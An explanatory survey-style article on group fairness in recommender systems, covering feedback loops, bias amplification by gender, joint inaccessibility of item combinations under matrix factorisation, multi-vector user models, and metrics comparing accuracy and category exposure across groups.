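Whether a user rates an item can also depend jointly on the item and the user's opinion of it. In January 2026, Mansoury, Huang and colleagues showed in *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* that high ratings are concentrated on popular items in four public datasets, including MovieLens. They changed the top ratings of the most popular items to the lowest possible rating and retrained a matrix factorisation model. The number of ratings per item stayed the same, but the recommendation lists covered more of the catalogue and spread exposure more evenly. Measured accuracy fell, although the test ratings had the original bias and so favoured the original model. In a milder change,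 they replaced each rating with its percentile among the ratings of the same item. For one method on MovieLens, this raised the number of different films recommended by 48 per cent and lowered ranking accuracy (NDCG) by 7.6 per cent. The experiments cover a single round of training. They also measure only item exposure, so they do not establish which user groups gain.

### The feedback loop step by step

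Suppose few women have rated a physics course, and the recommender gives it a low score for most women. The course does not make their top-K lists, so most of them never come across it and neither take nor rate it. They take and rate courses on their lists instead, which are mostly literature. When the service retrains, science makes up a smaller share of the women's records than before, and the predicted score for physics falls further or stays too low to make the lists.

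Yao and Huang note that observation bias is often part of a loop like this, and that both human advisers and algorithms can cause one. Cho and colleagues expect exposure to the less preferred category to shrink gradually. The overview *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes the general result as progressively worse recommendations for disadvantaged groups.

In a hypothetical example, women on a course site have made 100 recorded choices, 30 of them in science, which is also the share they would choose from the full catalogue. The recommender exaggerates the imbalance in the record, so if science makes up a share s of the record, it makes up s²/(s² + (1 − s)²) of the recommended list. In each round, women make 100 more choices and the service retrains on the whole record. In one version, they always choose from the list and take science as often as the list offers it. In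 the other, they make only half of their choices this way. They make the other half without the recommender, and 30 per cent of those are in science.

| Round | Science in record, all choices from list | Science in list | Science in record, half found elsewhere | Science in list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 15.5% | 30.0% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 22.8% | 8.0% | 26.4% | 11.4% |
| 3 | 17.8% | 4.5% | 24.5% | 9.5% |
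| 4 | 14.5% | 2.8% | 23.3% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 12.2% | 1.9% | 22.5% | 7.8% |

By the fifth round of the first version, the list contains almost no science, although the women's interest in it has not changed. If men started with 70 per cent science, their list would shift towards science by the same amount, and the difference in exposure between the groups would grow from 69 to 96 percentage points.

Choices made elsewhere slow the decline and eventually stop it. In the second version, the record settles at about 17 per cent science and the list at about 4 per cent, so women who rely on the list would still see very little science.

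The decline also depends on the recommender exaggerating group preferences. If it recommended science at exactly its recorded share, that share would stay at 30 per cent on average, however often it retrained. The share would rise if the recommender moved every group towards an even split. Whether real recommenders exaggerate group preferences is therefore a central question.

### Which recommenders amplify a group's preferences

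Tsintzou, Pitoura and Tsaparas (2019), in *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems*, measure the exaggeration. They start with the preference ratio, which is the share of a group's selections that fall in a category. Dividing it by the category's share of the catalogue gives the group's bias towards the category. Bias disparity is the relative change in that bias between the data and the recommendations:

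bias disparity = (bias in recommendations − bias in data) / bias in data

A bias disparity of zero means the recommendations keep the group's original share for the category, and −1 means the category has disappeared from them. The catalogue share cancels out of the calculation, so women's bias disparity for science in the first round of the illustration is (15.5 − 30)/30, or −0.48.

Tsintzou and colleagues tested a user-based neighbourhood method, which recommends what the most similar users have selected. They simulated two groups of equal size with opposite favourite categories. When up to 60 per cent of each group's selections were in its favourite category, the recommendations kept that share or reduced it. Above 60 per cent, they increased it sharply, and at about 80 per cent each group received almost nothing outside its favourite category. Over five rounds in which simulated users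 accepted about seven of ten recommendations, weak preferences became weaker and strong ones became stronger.

The result depended on group size. When both groups made 70 per cent of their selections in their favourite category, a group with at most 30 per cent of the users received recommendations that were closer to the larger group's taste than its own selections were. A group with 35 to 50 per cent of the users had its own preference amplified. A small group may therefore lose recommendations in its favourite category, while a larger group receives too many in its own.

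In MovieLens 1M, Tsintzou and colleagues compared recommendations of action and romance films for 981 men and 278 women who had rated many films in those genres. The men's bias disparity was +0.20 for action and −0.51 for romance. The women slightly preferred romance, but they were also recommended more action (+0.17) and less romance (−0.17). The pattern remained when the researchers cut the number of men to 278, and they conclude that group size was not the cause. But the women's figures shrank to +0.11 and −0.10, which suggests that group size caused part of the effect.

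In *Crank up the volume*, Lin, Mobasher and colleagues (2019) ran more methods on the same genres and numbers of users. Neighbourhood methods increased the share of action for both genders. Matrix factorisation with bias terms lowered it for both, bringing each group close to an even split, and SVD++ behaved similarly. A third factorisation method, which weights each entry by confidence, slightly reduced women's share of action and increased men's. The pattern was similar for crime and science fiction, where women and men have nearly the same preferences.

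The methods that dampened preferences also ranked films poorly. Their NDCG was 0.20 and 0.17, compared with 0.52 and 0.57 for the neighbourhood methods. A list that fails to reflect much of what a user likes will tend to look balanced, so the dampening is weak evidence that matrix factorisation protects minority tastes. Lin and colleagues also cite an earlier study of books in which matrix factorisation amplified bias more than neighbourhood methods did.

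Mansoury, Burke and colleagues (2019), in *Bias Disparity in Collaborative Recommendation*, compared neighbourhood and factorisation methods on data from the review site Yelp, covering 1,355 users and 1,272 businesses, with gender inferred from first names. Neighbourhood methods were more accurate and preserved women's and men's preferences more evenly. The researchers attributed this to the unusually dense data, since every user had rated at least 40 businesses. No family of methods reliably amplifies or dampens preferences, so a service would have to measure the effect on its own data.

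### What happens over many rounds

Few researchers have followed a recommender through repeated retraining. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a method for reducing bias over several rounds or on a live service. Only six of those reported both fairness and performance.

*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) reports an early simulation that tracked women and men separately. It used all of MovieLens 1M, in which 4,331 men supplied three-quarters of the ratings and 1,709 women the rest. The simulation ran three recommendation methods for 20 rounds. In each round, it trained the recommender, gave every user a list, picked one film from the list, with films nearer the top more likely to be picked, and added that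 film to the user's record with an estimated rating.

Under all three methods, the loop made the genres in women's and men's records more alike. The women's records moved towards the genre mix of the whole initial population, which men dominated. They also moved further from the women's original tastes than the men's records did from the men's. Women make up 28 per cent of MovieLens users, so this fits the finding of Tsintzou and colleagues that a small group is drawn towards a larger one.

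The simulation probably overstates the drift, because real users can skip recommendations they dislike. In the simulation, a film's chance of selection depended only on its position in the list, so a simulated woman who loved musicals was as likely to accept a war film as anyone else who saw it in the same position. Mansoury and colleagues also stress that the drift was in recorded preferences, and that people's underlying tastes may not have changed.

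*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated users with fixed tastes. In each round, each of 100 users picked one item based on how much they expected to enjoy it and how high it ranked in the list. Ten new items arrived every round, and the simulation mixed them into the lists at random to represent users discovering items in other ways. Some recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds, and ran for 50 more. Others trained after 10 rounds and then retrained in each of the next 90. The researchers ran the experiment in ten simulated worlds and compared the results with those of an ideal recommender that knew every user's tastes.

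When the recommender was trained only once, similar users' choices overlapped slightly more than under the ideal recommender, and the excess soon disappeared. With repeated training, the excess overlap kept growing for every method except random recommendation, without making users better off. Users who got less enjoyment than under the ideal recommender generally made choices that overlapped more with their nearest neighbour's. Chaney and colleagues suggest that these may be people whose tastes a low-dimensional model captures badly, but they did not define minority groups to test this directly. *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation toolkit, rebuilt the experiment from the published description and ran 400 trials per recommender. The results were not identical, but repeated training again made choices much more alike.

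A feedback loop can also change who uses the service. In a simulation from *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), a platform starts with 496 users from one group and 504 from another. When a user leaves, the chance that the replacement comes from a given group equals that group's current share of users. A group whose members leave more often therefore shrinks and then attracts fewer newcomers. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) presents the same case study and points out that the second group was not under-represented at the start. The loop can thus create an imbalance between groups that start out almost equal in size.

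### Evidence against inevitable narrowing

People also find items through search, friends, teachers and shops, and recent simulations take this into account. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, used Amazon purchase histories and let simulated shoppers follow the recommender only some of the time. The feedback loop made individual shoppers' purchases more varied but concentrated total demand on fewer products. Variety increased mainly among medium and heavy buyers and changed little among light buyers.

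In February 2026, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, the same group, qualified this result in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*. They simulated 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 Last.fm listeners for two years, with eight recommenders that retrained every month. The share of choices that users took from the recommender ranged from none to all. At the end, heavier use of the recommender generally went with more varied individual consumption, especially on Last.fm. But at each level of use, variety fell throughout the simulation.

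The fall in variety occurred at every level of recommender use, including zero, so it does not show that recommenders narrow people's choices. When simulated users chose for themselves, 40 per cent of their options were the items they had already consumed most, which encourages repetition even without a recommender. The measure of variety also covers only items that a person has consumed at least once. Someone who watches ten romances equally often and nothing else would get a perfect score, so the measure cannot show that a group never encounters a category.

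The effects on total demand varied widely. The Gini coefficient measures how concentrated sales are, from zero when all items sell equally to nearly one when a single item accounts for all sales. On the Amazon data, one method raised it from 0.71 with no use of the recommender to 0.95 with full use. On Last.fm the change was small, and an item-based neighbourhood method brought new listeners to niche artists. On both datasets, concentration grew more slowly as the months passed and appeared to level off.

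Studies of live services have also produced conflicting results. Barlacchi and colleagues cite some in which recommendations led individuals to explore more, and others in which people listened to less varied music over time.

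## Why one taste profile per user rules out some combinations of items

Matrix factorisation represents each user's tastes as a single vector, which cannot capture some combinations of tastes. A person who loves two kinds of item that few others love together may be recommended only one of them, however many ratings they supply. This problem is separate from low-rank truncation, because a model can represent both kinds of item well and still be unable to put them in the same list.

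*The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* (Guo, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to the way collaborative filtering carries over dislikes, as well as likes, between similar users. If Bob and Alice both enjoy opera and Alice dislikes heavy metal, the method predicts that Bob will probably dislike heavy metal too. When most opera lovers dislike metal, training places the vectors for the two kinds of music far apart, and no user vector is close to both.

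### Reaching a single item

Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, started with single items. They say a user can reach an item if some permitted change to the user's ratings would put it on the user's recommendation list. The permitted changes might be edits to old ratings, or ratings of newly recommended items. An item is available if at least one user can reach it.

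Without bias terms, an item's score is the dot product of its vector and the user's, which measures how far the item lies in the user's direction. If each item is a point, a rubber band stretched around all the points encloses their convex hull, whose corners are called vertices. The furthest point in any direction is always a vertex, so an item can rank first for some user only if it is a vertex.

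Dean and colleagues audited models trained on MovieLens 10M, which has about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films. With 16 dimensions, about 60 per cent of the films passed the test for users who had rated fewer than 100 films. With 256 or 512 dimensions, about 99 per cent passed. The test uses only one user vector per film, a copy of the film's own vector, so true availability may be higher. The films that failed tended to have fewer ratings and lower average ratings.

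### Reaching several items together

Guo and colleagues extend the idea to sets. A set of K items is jointly accessible if some user vector makes it the top-K list. The total score of a set S is the user vector times the sum of the set's item vectors, and the top-K list is the set with the highest total. The corner rule therefore applies to these sums. S is jointly accessible if and only if

Σᵢ∈S vᵢ is a vertex of conv{ Σᵢ∈T vᵢ : T has K items }

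where vᵢ is the vector of item i, T ranges over every possible set of K items, and conv means the convex hull.

Suppose a catalogue has four items: East at (1, 0), North at (0, 1), West at (−1, 0) and South at (0, −1). For a user with the vector (a, b), their scores are a, b, −a and −b. Each item is a corner of the hull and comes first for some user. East, for example, comes first whenever a is larger than both b and −b.

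East and West cannot fill a top-2 list together. If a is positive, West has a negative score, while either North or South scores at least zero, so West comes third at best. The sums show the same thing. The four neighbouring pairs add up to (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), the corners of a square. East and West add up to (0, 0), the middle of the square, and so do North and South.

More ratings do not help. If a user gives East and West the same high rating, the two ratings pull the user's vector in opposite directions and the best fit is (0, 0), which scores all four items equally. If the user rates East slightly higher, the vector points towards East and West ranks last. A service that removed items the user had already seen would recommend West only after everything else, so in a catalogue of thousands of items the user might never see it.

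### Bias terms and extra dimensions

The bias terms in the usual rating formula relax this result a little. If East and West are generally popular and each has a bias of 0.5, the predicted ratings for a user at (0, 0) are 0.5 for each of them and zero for the other two items, so East and West appear on the list together. This works only for users with weak tastes, whose vectors are close to zero. North and South still cannot appear together. Bias terms can also keep items off the list, because real ratings are bounded and may not move a user's vector far enough to overcome a low item bias.

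Adding a dimension makes more difference. If East and West had a third coordinate of 1, and North and South had −1, the user vector (0, 0, 1) would rank East and West highest. All six pairs would then be possible.

Research on text search, where a query vector takes the place of the user vector, shows how many dimensions larger catalogues need. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) cites a classical result that 2K + 1 dimensions are enough to retrieve every set of K items, however large the catalogue. For a list of ten, 21 dimensions are enough, which is near the bottom of the usual range of 20 to 100.

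However, the gap between the scores of wanted and unwanted items may be tiny. For pairs from a catalogue of 4,000 items, the construction that Bangachev and colleagues analyse guarantees a gap of only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ on a scale from −1 to 1. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) calculate how many dimensions a usable gap of 0.2 requires. To separate every possible set of ten items from the rest by that gap, a model needs at least 33 dimensions with 10,000 items and at least 52 with a million, and it may need more.

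Training may not make full use of the available dimensions. Weller and colleagues found that even vectors fitted directly to the test answers needed more than 18 dimensions to retrieve every pair from 100 documents. Bangachev and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a different training objective and came close to the theoretical minimum of five.

*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) examined the two issues separately on 20 search datasets. For nearly all of the datasets, there were query vectors that would have retrieved at least 95 per cent of the relevant documents, but the trained models rarely retrieved more than 50 per cent.

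In *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, Ohsaka and Togashi (2023) found that models with more dimensions could recommend more of the catalogue. Some of their models were almost equally accurate but differed greatly in how much of it they recommended. In a simulation with repeated retraining on MovieLens 20M, models with 128 and 256 dimensions found fewer of the items users liked than a 64-dimensional model in the first round, but more in later rounds. A service that tested only the first round would therefore have chosen a model that did worse later. These experiments counted single items, so they do not show whether unusual combinations became more common.

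### Experiments on pairs of items

Guo and colleagues tested combinations directly, using top-2 lists. They simulated 69,878 users and 10,677 items, and gave each user two random taste vectors. A user's true rating of an item was the higher of the scores from these two vectors. They then trained ordinary matrix factorisation, with one vector per user, and looked at the 400 most popular items, which form 79,800 pairs.

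The trained model recommended 35.7 per cent of these pairs to at least one user, whereas a recommender using users' true tastes would have recommended 53.5 per cent. Giving every user a random pair would have covered about 58 per cent, so 100 per cent is not the right benchmark. The trained model recommended the most similar items together more than ten times as often as the least similar ones. The difference was small when recommendations were based on true tastes.

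On MovieLens 10M, the model recommended 89 per cent of the 400 films to at least one user, but it recommended only 8.1 per cent of the pairs together to at least one user. It recommended the most similar films together almost 100 times as often as the least similar. Nobody knows these users' true tastes, and many people may want two similar films, so the 8.1 per cent does not measure how many suitable pairs the model missed.

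Guo and colleagues also tested whether any user could be recommended both items in a given pair. For each pair, they built the vector of an imaginary user who liked only those two items. For most pairs of MovieLens films, even this user was not recommended both. The method is approximate, so a suitable vector may still exist for some of these pairs.

In the first simulation, increasing the number of dimensions from 32 to 64 made it possible to construct a suitable vector for most pairs. Prediction error also fell, but the lists that simulated users received did not become more varied, even with 128 dimensions. Similarly, Wikum and colleagues found that in text search, suitable vectors often exist but training does not find them.

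### Are cultural minorities hit hardest?

Guo and colleagues argue that the problem may especially affect cultural minorities. If most people dislike items from a minority culture, the model places those items far from generally popular ones. It will then recommend only one kind to members of the minority who like both.

The test used 20,000 simulated users and 500 items divided among five topics, one of which was the minority topic. A fifth of the users were minority users, who liked the minority topic and one other topic equally. More than 99 per cent of the items recommended to them came from the minority topic, compared with about 45 per cent if the recommendations had matched their true tastes. None of them received a pair from two different topics, although 30 per cent should have. Only about 35 per cent of the pairs that combined the minority topic with another were accessible, even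 for an imaginary user who liked only the two items in the pair.

In this case, minority users get their own culture's items but miss popular ones they would also enjoy, whereas a low-rank model that drops a minority's pattern gives them popular items they do not like.

The result depends on other users disliking the minority's items, which is built into the simulation. In 20 of the 64 dimensions, the minority topic has negative values and the other topics have positive ones. If the vectors were otherwise random, the cosine similarity between the minority topic and each of the others would be about −0.2, so the opposition is mild.

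Suppose instead that 90 majority users and 10 minority users all like a popular film, and that the minority users also like a film from their own culture. If the majority users dislike the second film, and we code a like as 1 and a dislike as −1, the cosine similarity between the two films' ratings is −0.8. If the majority users have never rated it and the model treats the missing ratings as zeros, the similarity is +0.32. If the model ignores the missing ratings, it can compare the films using only the ratings of the ten people who like both. The ratings don't push the films to opposite sides in either of the last two cases.

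If other users ignore a minority's preferred items rather than dislike them, the minority can still see fewer of those items because of shrinkage or truncation, but joint inaccessibility is unlikely to be the cause. The genre averages from MovieLens 1M suggest that such indifference may be common, at least between women and men, although the missing ratings may hide some dislike.

The mechanism can also affect someone who loves two very popular genres if fans of each genre tend to dislike the other, so it does not require a minority group.

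### Giving each user several vectors

Guo and colleagues propose giving each user m vectors instead of one, and scoring each item j by the vector that suits it best:

s(j) = max(u₁ · vⱼ, u₂ · vⱼ, …, uₘ · vⱼ)

A low score from one vector then no longer cancels a high score from another. In the compass example, a user with the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) has a score of 1 for East and West and 0 for North and South.

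They prove that if every item can come first for some single vector, and m is at least K, then every set of K items is jointly accessible. To prove this, they give the user one vector for each wanted item, under which that item comes first, and scale the vectors until the K top scores are equal. No other item can then score higher.

The scaling step requires each item to come first with a positive score, a condition that the theorem does not state. The condition always holds when the item vectors have equal length, as in the simulations, but not in general. With items at (0.1, 0), (10, 0), (5, 5) and (5, −5), each can come first for some user, yet no pair of user vectors puts the first two items together on a top-2 list.

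The full guarantee for a list of ten would require ten vectors per user, though someone with two distinct tastes may need only two. The guarantee is only that suitable vectors exist. The comparison in the experiments used the simulated users' true tastes, so it does not show that a trained multi-vector model would learn such vectors.

Industry was already using the idea. *Multi-Interest Recommendation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that MIND, a model published in 2019, handled major traffic on the home page of the Chinese shopping app Tmall, and that researchers had published 172 papers on such methods by March 2025. However, *Unified Slate and Top-k User Modeling Under the Mixed Multinomial Logit Model* (2026) points out that these methods still have no mathematical guarantee of discovering a user's different needs.

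Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can One Embedding Fit All?*, tested whether giving each user several vectors helps people with broad interests. On four datasets, users whose histories covered more varied categories generally got less accurate recommendations. The researchers then added several vectors per user to LightGCN, a collaborative filtering model that treats users and items as a network. In the table, recall is the share of a user's held-out items that appear in the top 20 recommendations. The gap is the standard deviation of recall across groups with narrower and broader interests. Variety is the chance that two recommended items come from different categories.

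| Dataset | Recall, one vector | Recall, several | Gap, one vector | Gap, several | Variety, one vector | Variety, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Epinions (product reviews) | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Cosmetics | 0.212 | 0.241 | 0.126 | 0.119 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Anime | 0.402 | 0.424 | 0.038 | 0.043 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

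Recall rose clearly on two datasets, but the gap narrowed on only one, where variety also fell most. When Zhao and colleagues grouped users by the similarity of their items' vectors instead of by category, the gap narrowed on three of the four datasets. With a second base model, variety by category rose on all four. Giving each user several vectors can therefore improve accuracy without reliably widening the range of categories people see.

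*Synergizing Implicit and Explicit User Interests* (2025) describes a Pinterest system that finds candidate items using some interests derived from behaviour and others taken from a list of named topics. For one randomly chosen user, a single vector did not cover all their interests. The behavioural part of the new system missed an interest in education, but the topic-based part recovered it.

Generative models offer another approach, because they can produce varied candidates without matching each one to a single user vector. *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) describes a viewer whose history forms two clusters, vehicles and cooking. The generative model's candidates matched this pattern better than those of a model that compared user and item vectors. Both reports illustrate this with selected cases, which do not show how often such users benefit.

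## Why equal accuracy across groups does not ensure equal exposure

Researchers most often define a recommender as fair to its users if it works equally well for every group (Rampisela, 2026, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*). The reasoning is that people who keep getting irrelevant suggestions, for instance from a job site, have a harder time finding what they need and may leave. To check this kind of fairness, researchers compute an accuracy measure such as precision or NDCG for each user, average it within each group and compare the averages. If the averages match, the recommender has accuracy parity.

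Accuracy parity does not account for an item's category, because the accuracy measures it compares do not. If eight of the ten courses on every student's list suit that student, precision at 10 is 0.8 for both women and men, even if the women's lists contain only literature and the men's only science. Rampisela acknowledges that a recommender can be equally effective for two groups and still recommend different kinds of items to each, which may perpetuate stereotypes.

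### Early audits by age and gender

In *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018) compared recommendation accuracy across ages and genders on two datasets. Accuracy differed between groups, and the differences sometimes, but not always, followed group size. A group with little data may therefore get worse recommendations, but group size alone does not determine accuracy.

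In *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2022) repeated the audit with a different factorisation model on Last.fm 360K and MovieLens 1M. They hid a fifth of each test user's items, generated 1,000 recommendations per user and computed NDCG. On both datasets, average NDCG was higher for men than for women and tended to fall with age, though on Last.fm the decline with age became clear only when they divided listeners into age bands of roughly equal size. Listeners from countries with many users in the data also got better recommendations, but there was no such trend by GDP. However, on each dataset the gender difference was not statistically significant under at least one other accuracy measure.

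Neophytou and colleagues then trained a model to predict each user's NDCG from personal characteristics and behaviour. The best predictor was how much the person had used the service, followed by how popular their chosen items were. Age and gender mattered less. On Last.fm, 16 per cent of men and 11 per cent of women were in the highest of seven usage bands, so the gender gap may exist partly because women supplied less data. The researchers warn that this does not make the recommender fair, because poor recommendations may be one reason some people use the service less.

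### Gaps that cancel out

A single average per group can mislead even as a measure of accuracy. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *Hidden Disparities in Ranking*, simulated a job site with 8,000 users and 300 offers divided equally among managerial, administrative and other jobs. Women and men had the same true interests, but the recorded history left out some of the women's interest in managerial jobs and an equal proportion of the men's interest in administrative jobs.

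The researchers trained ranking models on this history and tested them against the true interests. The overall difference in NDCG between women and men stayed close to zero however much of the history was missing. But as more of it was missing, women got worse recommendations for managerial jobs and men got worse recommendations for administrative jobs. These two gaps cancelled out because the researchers had made the omissions equally strong. On a real site the gaps would rarely cancel out completely, but they could still partly offset each other.

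### Four measures of unequal error

Yao and Huang avoid this problem by comparing errors item by item. For each item *j*, let wⱼ be the average prediction minus the average actual rating among the women who rated it, and let mⱼ be the same difference for men. A negative value means that the predictions were too low. With *n* items, the four measures are:

value unfairness = (1/n) Σⱼ |wⱼ − mⱼ|

absolute unfairness = (1/n) Σⱼ | |wⱼ| − |mⱼ| |

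underestimation unfairness = (1/n) Σⱼ |max(0, −wⱼ) − max(0, −mⱼ)|

overestimation unfairness = (1/n) Σⱼ |max(0, wⱼ) − max(0, mⱼ)|

The table gives the four results for a single physics course, with errors in stars.

| Predictions for women | Predictions for men | Value | Absolute | Underestimation | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 too low | 0.5 too high | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 too low | Correct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
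| Correct | 1 too high | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 too low | 1 too low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Value unfairness accounts for the direction of the errors, while absolute unfairness compares only their size. In the first row the errors are equally large, so absolute unfairness is zero, even though the recommender will push men towards physics and women away from it. Yao and Huang suggest using underestimation unfairness where a missed recommendation does the most harm, as when a top student never hears of a subject she would excel in. They suggest overestimation unfairness where checking each recommendation takes a lot of time.

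Under these formulas, an item's value unfairness is the sum of its underestimation and overestimation unfairness, and its absolute unfairness can never be larger than its value unfairness. This contradicts an example from Yao and Huang, who say that absolute unfairness would be high and value unfairness might be low if women's predictions were off by two points in either direction and men's by at most one. But the formula for absolute unfairness averages the errors of all the women who rated an item before it removes the sign, so errors in opposite directions cancel out.

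### What these measures detect

A group can miss a category because the predictions for that group are too low. In the opening section's example, predictions were a full star too low for women and off by 0.1 stars for men, but the overall RMSE was only 0.33. If the men's predictions are 0.1 stars too high on every course, value unfairness is 1.1, underestimation unfairness is 1.0, absolute unfairness is 0.9 and overestimation unfairness is 0.1. The first three values therefore reveal a problem that is not apparent from the RMSE.

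However, all four measures average over the whole catalogue. If the same errors affected only 10 science courses out of 300, and all other predictions were correct, value unfairness would be 0.04. An auditor interested in science courses should compute the measures for them separately.

In the second case, the predictions match each group's average but are wrong for individuals. Suppose the recommender predicts a 0.32 chance of liking science for every woman and 0.68 for every man, which are the group averages in Yao and Huang's simulation. All four kinds of unfairness are then zero when measured against the true probabilities.

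Comparing accuracy would not help either. The prediction is off by 0.12 for four in five members of each gender and by 0.48 for the rest, so the RMSE is 0.24 for both women and men. Yet with a threshold of 0.5, science courses would be shown to every man and no woman.

In the third case, the predictions are right for nearly everyone, so the errors are close to zero and so are the measures.

A further limit in all three cases is that wⱼ and mⱼ cover only people who have rated the item. If the site has shown physics to just 10 of 100 women, the other 90 have no effect on the result. If no woman has rated the course, its average for women is undefined.

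### The case against equal average predictions

An older proposal compares the predictions directly and leaves the ratings out. It applies demographic parity, the rule that a favourable outcome should be equally likely in every group. For predicted ratings, Yao and Huang define the departure from it as

non-parity = |average prediction for women − average prediction for men|

They argue that this standard is appropriate only when preferences are unrelated to the group. Where women and men have different preferences, requiring equal average predictions makes the predicted ratings less accurate and the recommendations worse. For the same reason, a high non-parity score may just reflect a difference in the groups' actual ratings.

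Their experiments partly support this. They trained matrix factorisation with each measure in turn as a penalty, so that training minimised error and unfairness together. In the simulation, penalising non-parity reduced it from 0.36 to 0.25 but raised value unfairness from 0.65 to 0.70. The overall error barely changed, so a penalty of this strength did not cause the feared loss of accuracy. Penalising value unfairness worked much better, cutting it from 0.65 to 0.25 and the overall error from 0.32 to 0.13.

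The effects were small on real ratings. Yao and Huang used data from 2,953 MovieLens users who had each rated at least 50 films in the five chosen genres. The value penalty reduced value unfairness from 0.234 to 0.223 stars and barely changed overall error.

Non-parity is also too coarse to detect unequal exposure. Without any penalty, the average predictions for women and men on MovieLens differed by only 0.036 stars, even though the two groups differ greatly in how often they rate each genre. Suppose a recommender predicts 4.5 stars for literature and 2.5 for science for every woman, and the reverse for every man. If the catalogue is half literature and half science, both groups have an average prediction of 3.5, so non-parity is zero. But with a threshold of 4.0, women would see only literature and men only science.

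### A perfect score with no science

Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, women have given science courses an average of 0.05 and men 0.70, and the recommender predicts these averages correctly. All four of Yao and Huang's measures are then zero. But if the recommender shows only courses with predicted ratings above 0.5, it shows science courses to men and never to women.

If the service raised its science predictions for women to 0.60 so that the courses would appear in their lists, value unfairness and overestimation unfairness on those courses would both rise from 0 to 0.55, making the recommender less fair by these measures. If the service instead left the predictions alone and added a few science courses to each woman's list afterwards, both measures would stay at zero, because they depend only on predictions and ratings.

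Yao and Huang set out to penalise unequal errors while allowing for real differences in preference, so their measures can be satisfied even when groups are shown different items. They assume that ratings reflect what people want, but acknowledge that real data probably violate this assumption. For example, a student's rating of a course also depends on whether the class was welcoming. If women rated physics low because of how others treated them in class, a low prediction would match their ratings but misjudge their interest in the subject. Even when a lack of interest is real, whether a recommender should act on it is a moral question that no measure of prediction error can settle.

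### Similar precision, different genres

Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal (2025), in *Unmasking Gender Bias in Recommendation Systems and Enhancing Category-Aware Fairness*, showed on real data that similar accuracy for women and men does not ensure similar exposure. They trained four recommenders on MovieLens 100K, which has about 99,000 ratings from 943 people. They took equal numbers of women and men from the test data and generated a top-10 list for each person. Precision at 10 was similar for women and men under all four recommenders, but women's lists had a larger share of romance and men's lists had a larger share of action. The size of these differences varied by recommender.

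To measure such differences, Kheya and colleagues start with category coverage, the average share of a group's lists that a category fills. For category *c* and group *G* it is

CC(c, G) = average over users in G of [ (1/K) Σ C(v, c) / |C(v)| ]

where the sum runs over the K items *v* on the user's list, C(v, c) is 1 if the item belongs to the category and 0 if not, and |C(v)| is the number of categories the item belongs to. A romantic comedy therefore counts as half a romance and half a comedy. The gender balance score adds up the differences over all categories:

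GBS = Σ over c of |CC(c, women) − CC(c, men)|

If women's lists average 50 per cent romance, 30 per cent drama and 20 per cent action, and men's average 20, 30 and 50 per cent, the differences add up to a score of 0.3 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.6. Despite its name, a higher score means less balance. The score ranges from 0, when the average shares are identical, to 2, when the two groups have no category in common. Half the score is the share of one group's list that would have to change category to match the other's. With a score of 0.17, about four films on a list of 50 would have to change.

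Category coverage ignores position, so a film in 50th place counts as much as one in first place. Kheya and colleagues also define four versions that take position into account and one that compares a category's presence on the lists with its size in the catalogue.

The scores come from lists of 50 items on MovieLens 100K, MovieLens 1M and the Yelp review data. On MovieLens 1M, the imbalance was 0.02 for a user-based neighbourhood method, 0.18 for matrix factorisation, 0.26 for VAE-CF and 0.31 for NeuMF. VAE-CF is a neural network that compresses each user's history and reconstructs it, and NeuMF combines matrix factorisation with a neural network. The neighbourhood method's lists may look balanced only because they were inaccurate, since its NDCG was 0.018, compared with 0.152 for matrix factorisation.

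### Training for balanced categories

Kheya and colleagues then used the score as a penalty in training. The model minimises

α × (gender balance score) + (1 − α) × (recommendation loss)

where α sets the weight of the penalty, and the researchers rescale the score so that the two parts have similar sizes. Membership of a top-K list changes abruptly, which ordinary training methods cannot handle, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation. They tried values of α up to 0.6 and chose one for each model and dataset that reduced imbalance without, in their judgement, costing too much accuracy.

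| Dataset | Model | Imbalance without penalty | Imbalance with penalty | NDCG without penalty | NDCG with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | Matrix factorisation | 0.029 | 0.023 | 0.198 | 0.179 |
| MovieLens 100K | VAE-CF | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.164 | 0.158 |
| MovieLens 100K | NeuMF | 0.172 | 0.033 | 0.240 | 0.231 |
| MovieLens 1M | Matrix factorisation | 0.178 | 0.116 | 0.152 | 0.116 |
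| MovieLens 1M | VAE-CF | 0.255 | 0.223 | 0.147 | 0.142 |
| MovieLens 1M | NeuMF | 0.310 | 0.150 | 0.134 | 0.136 |
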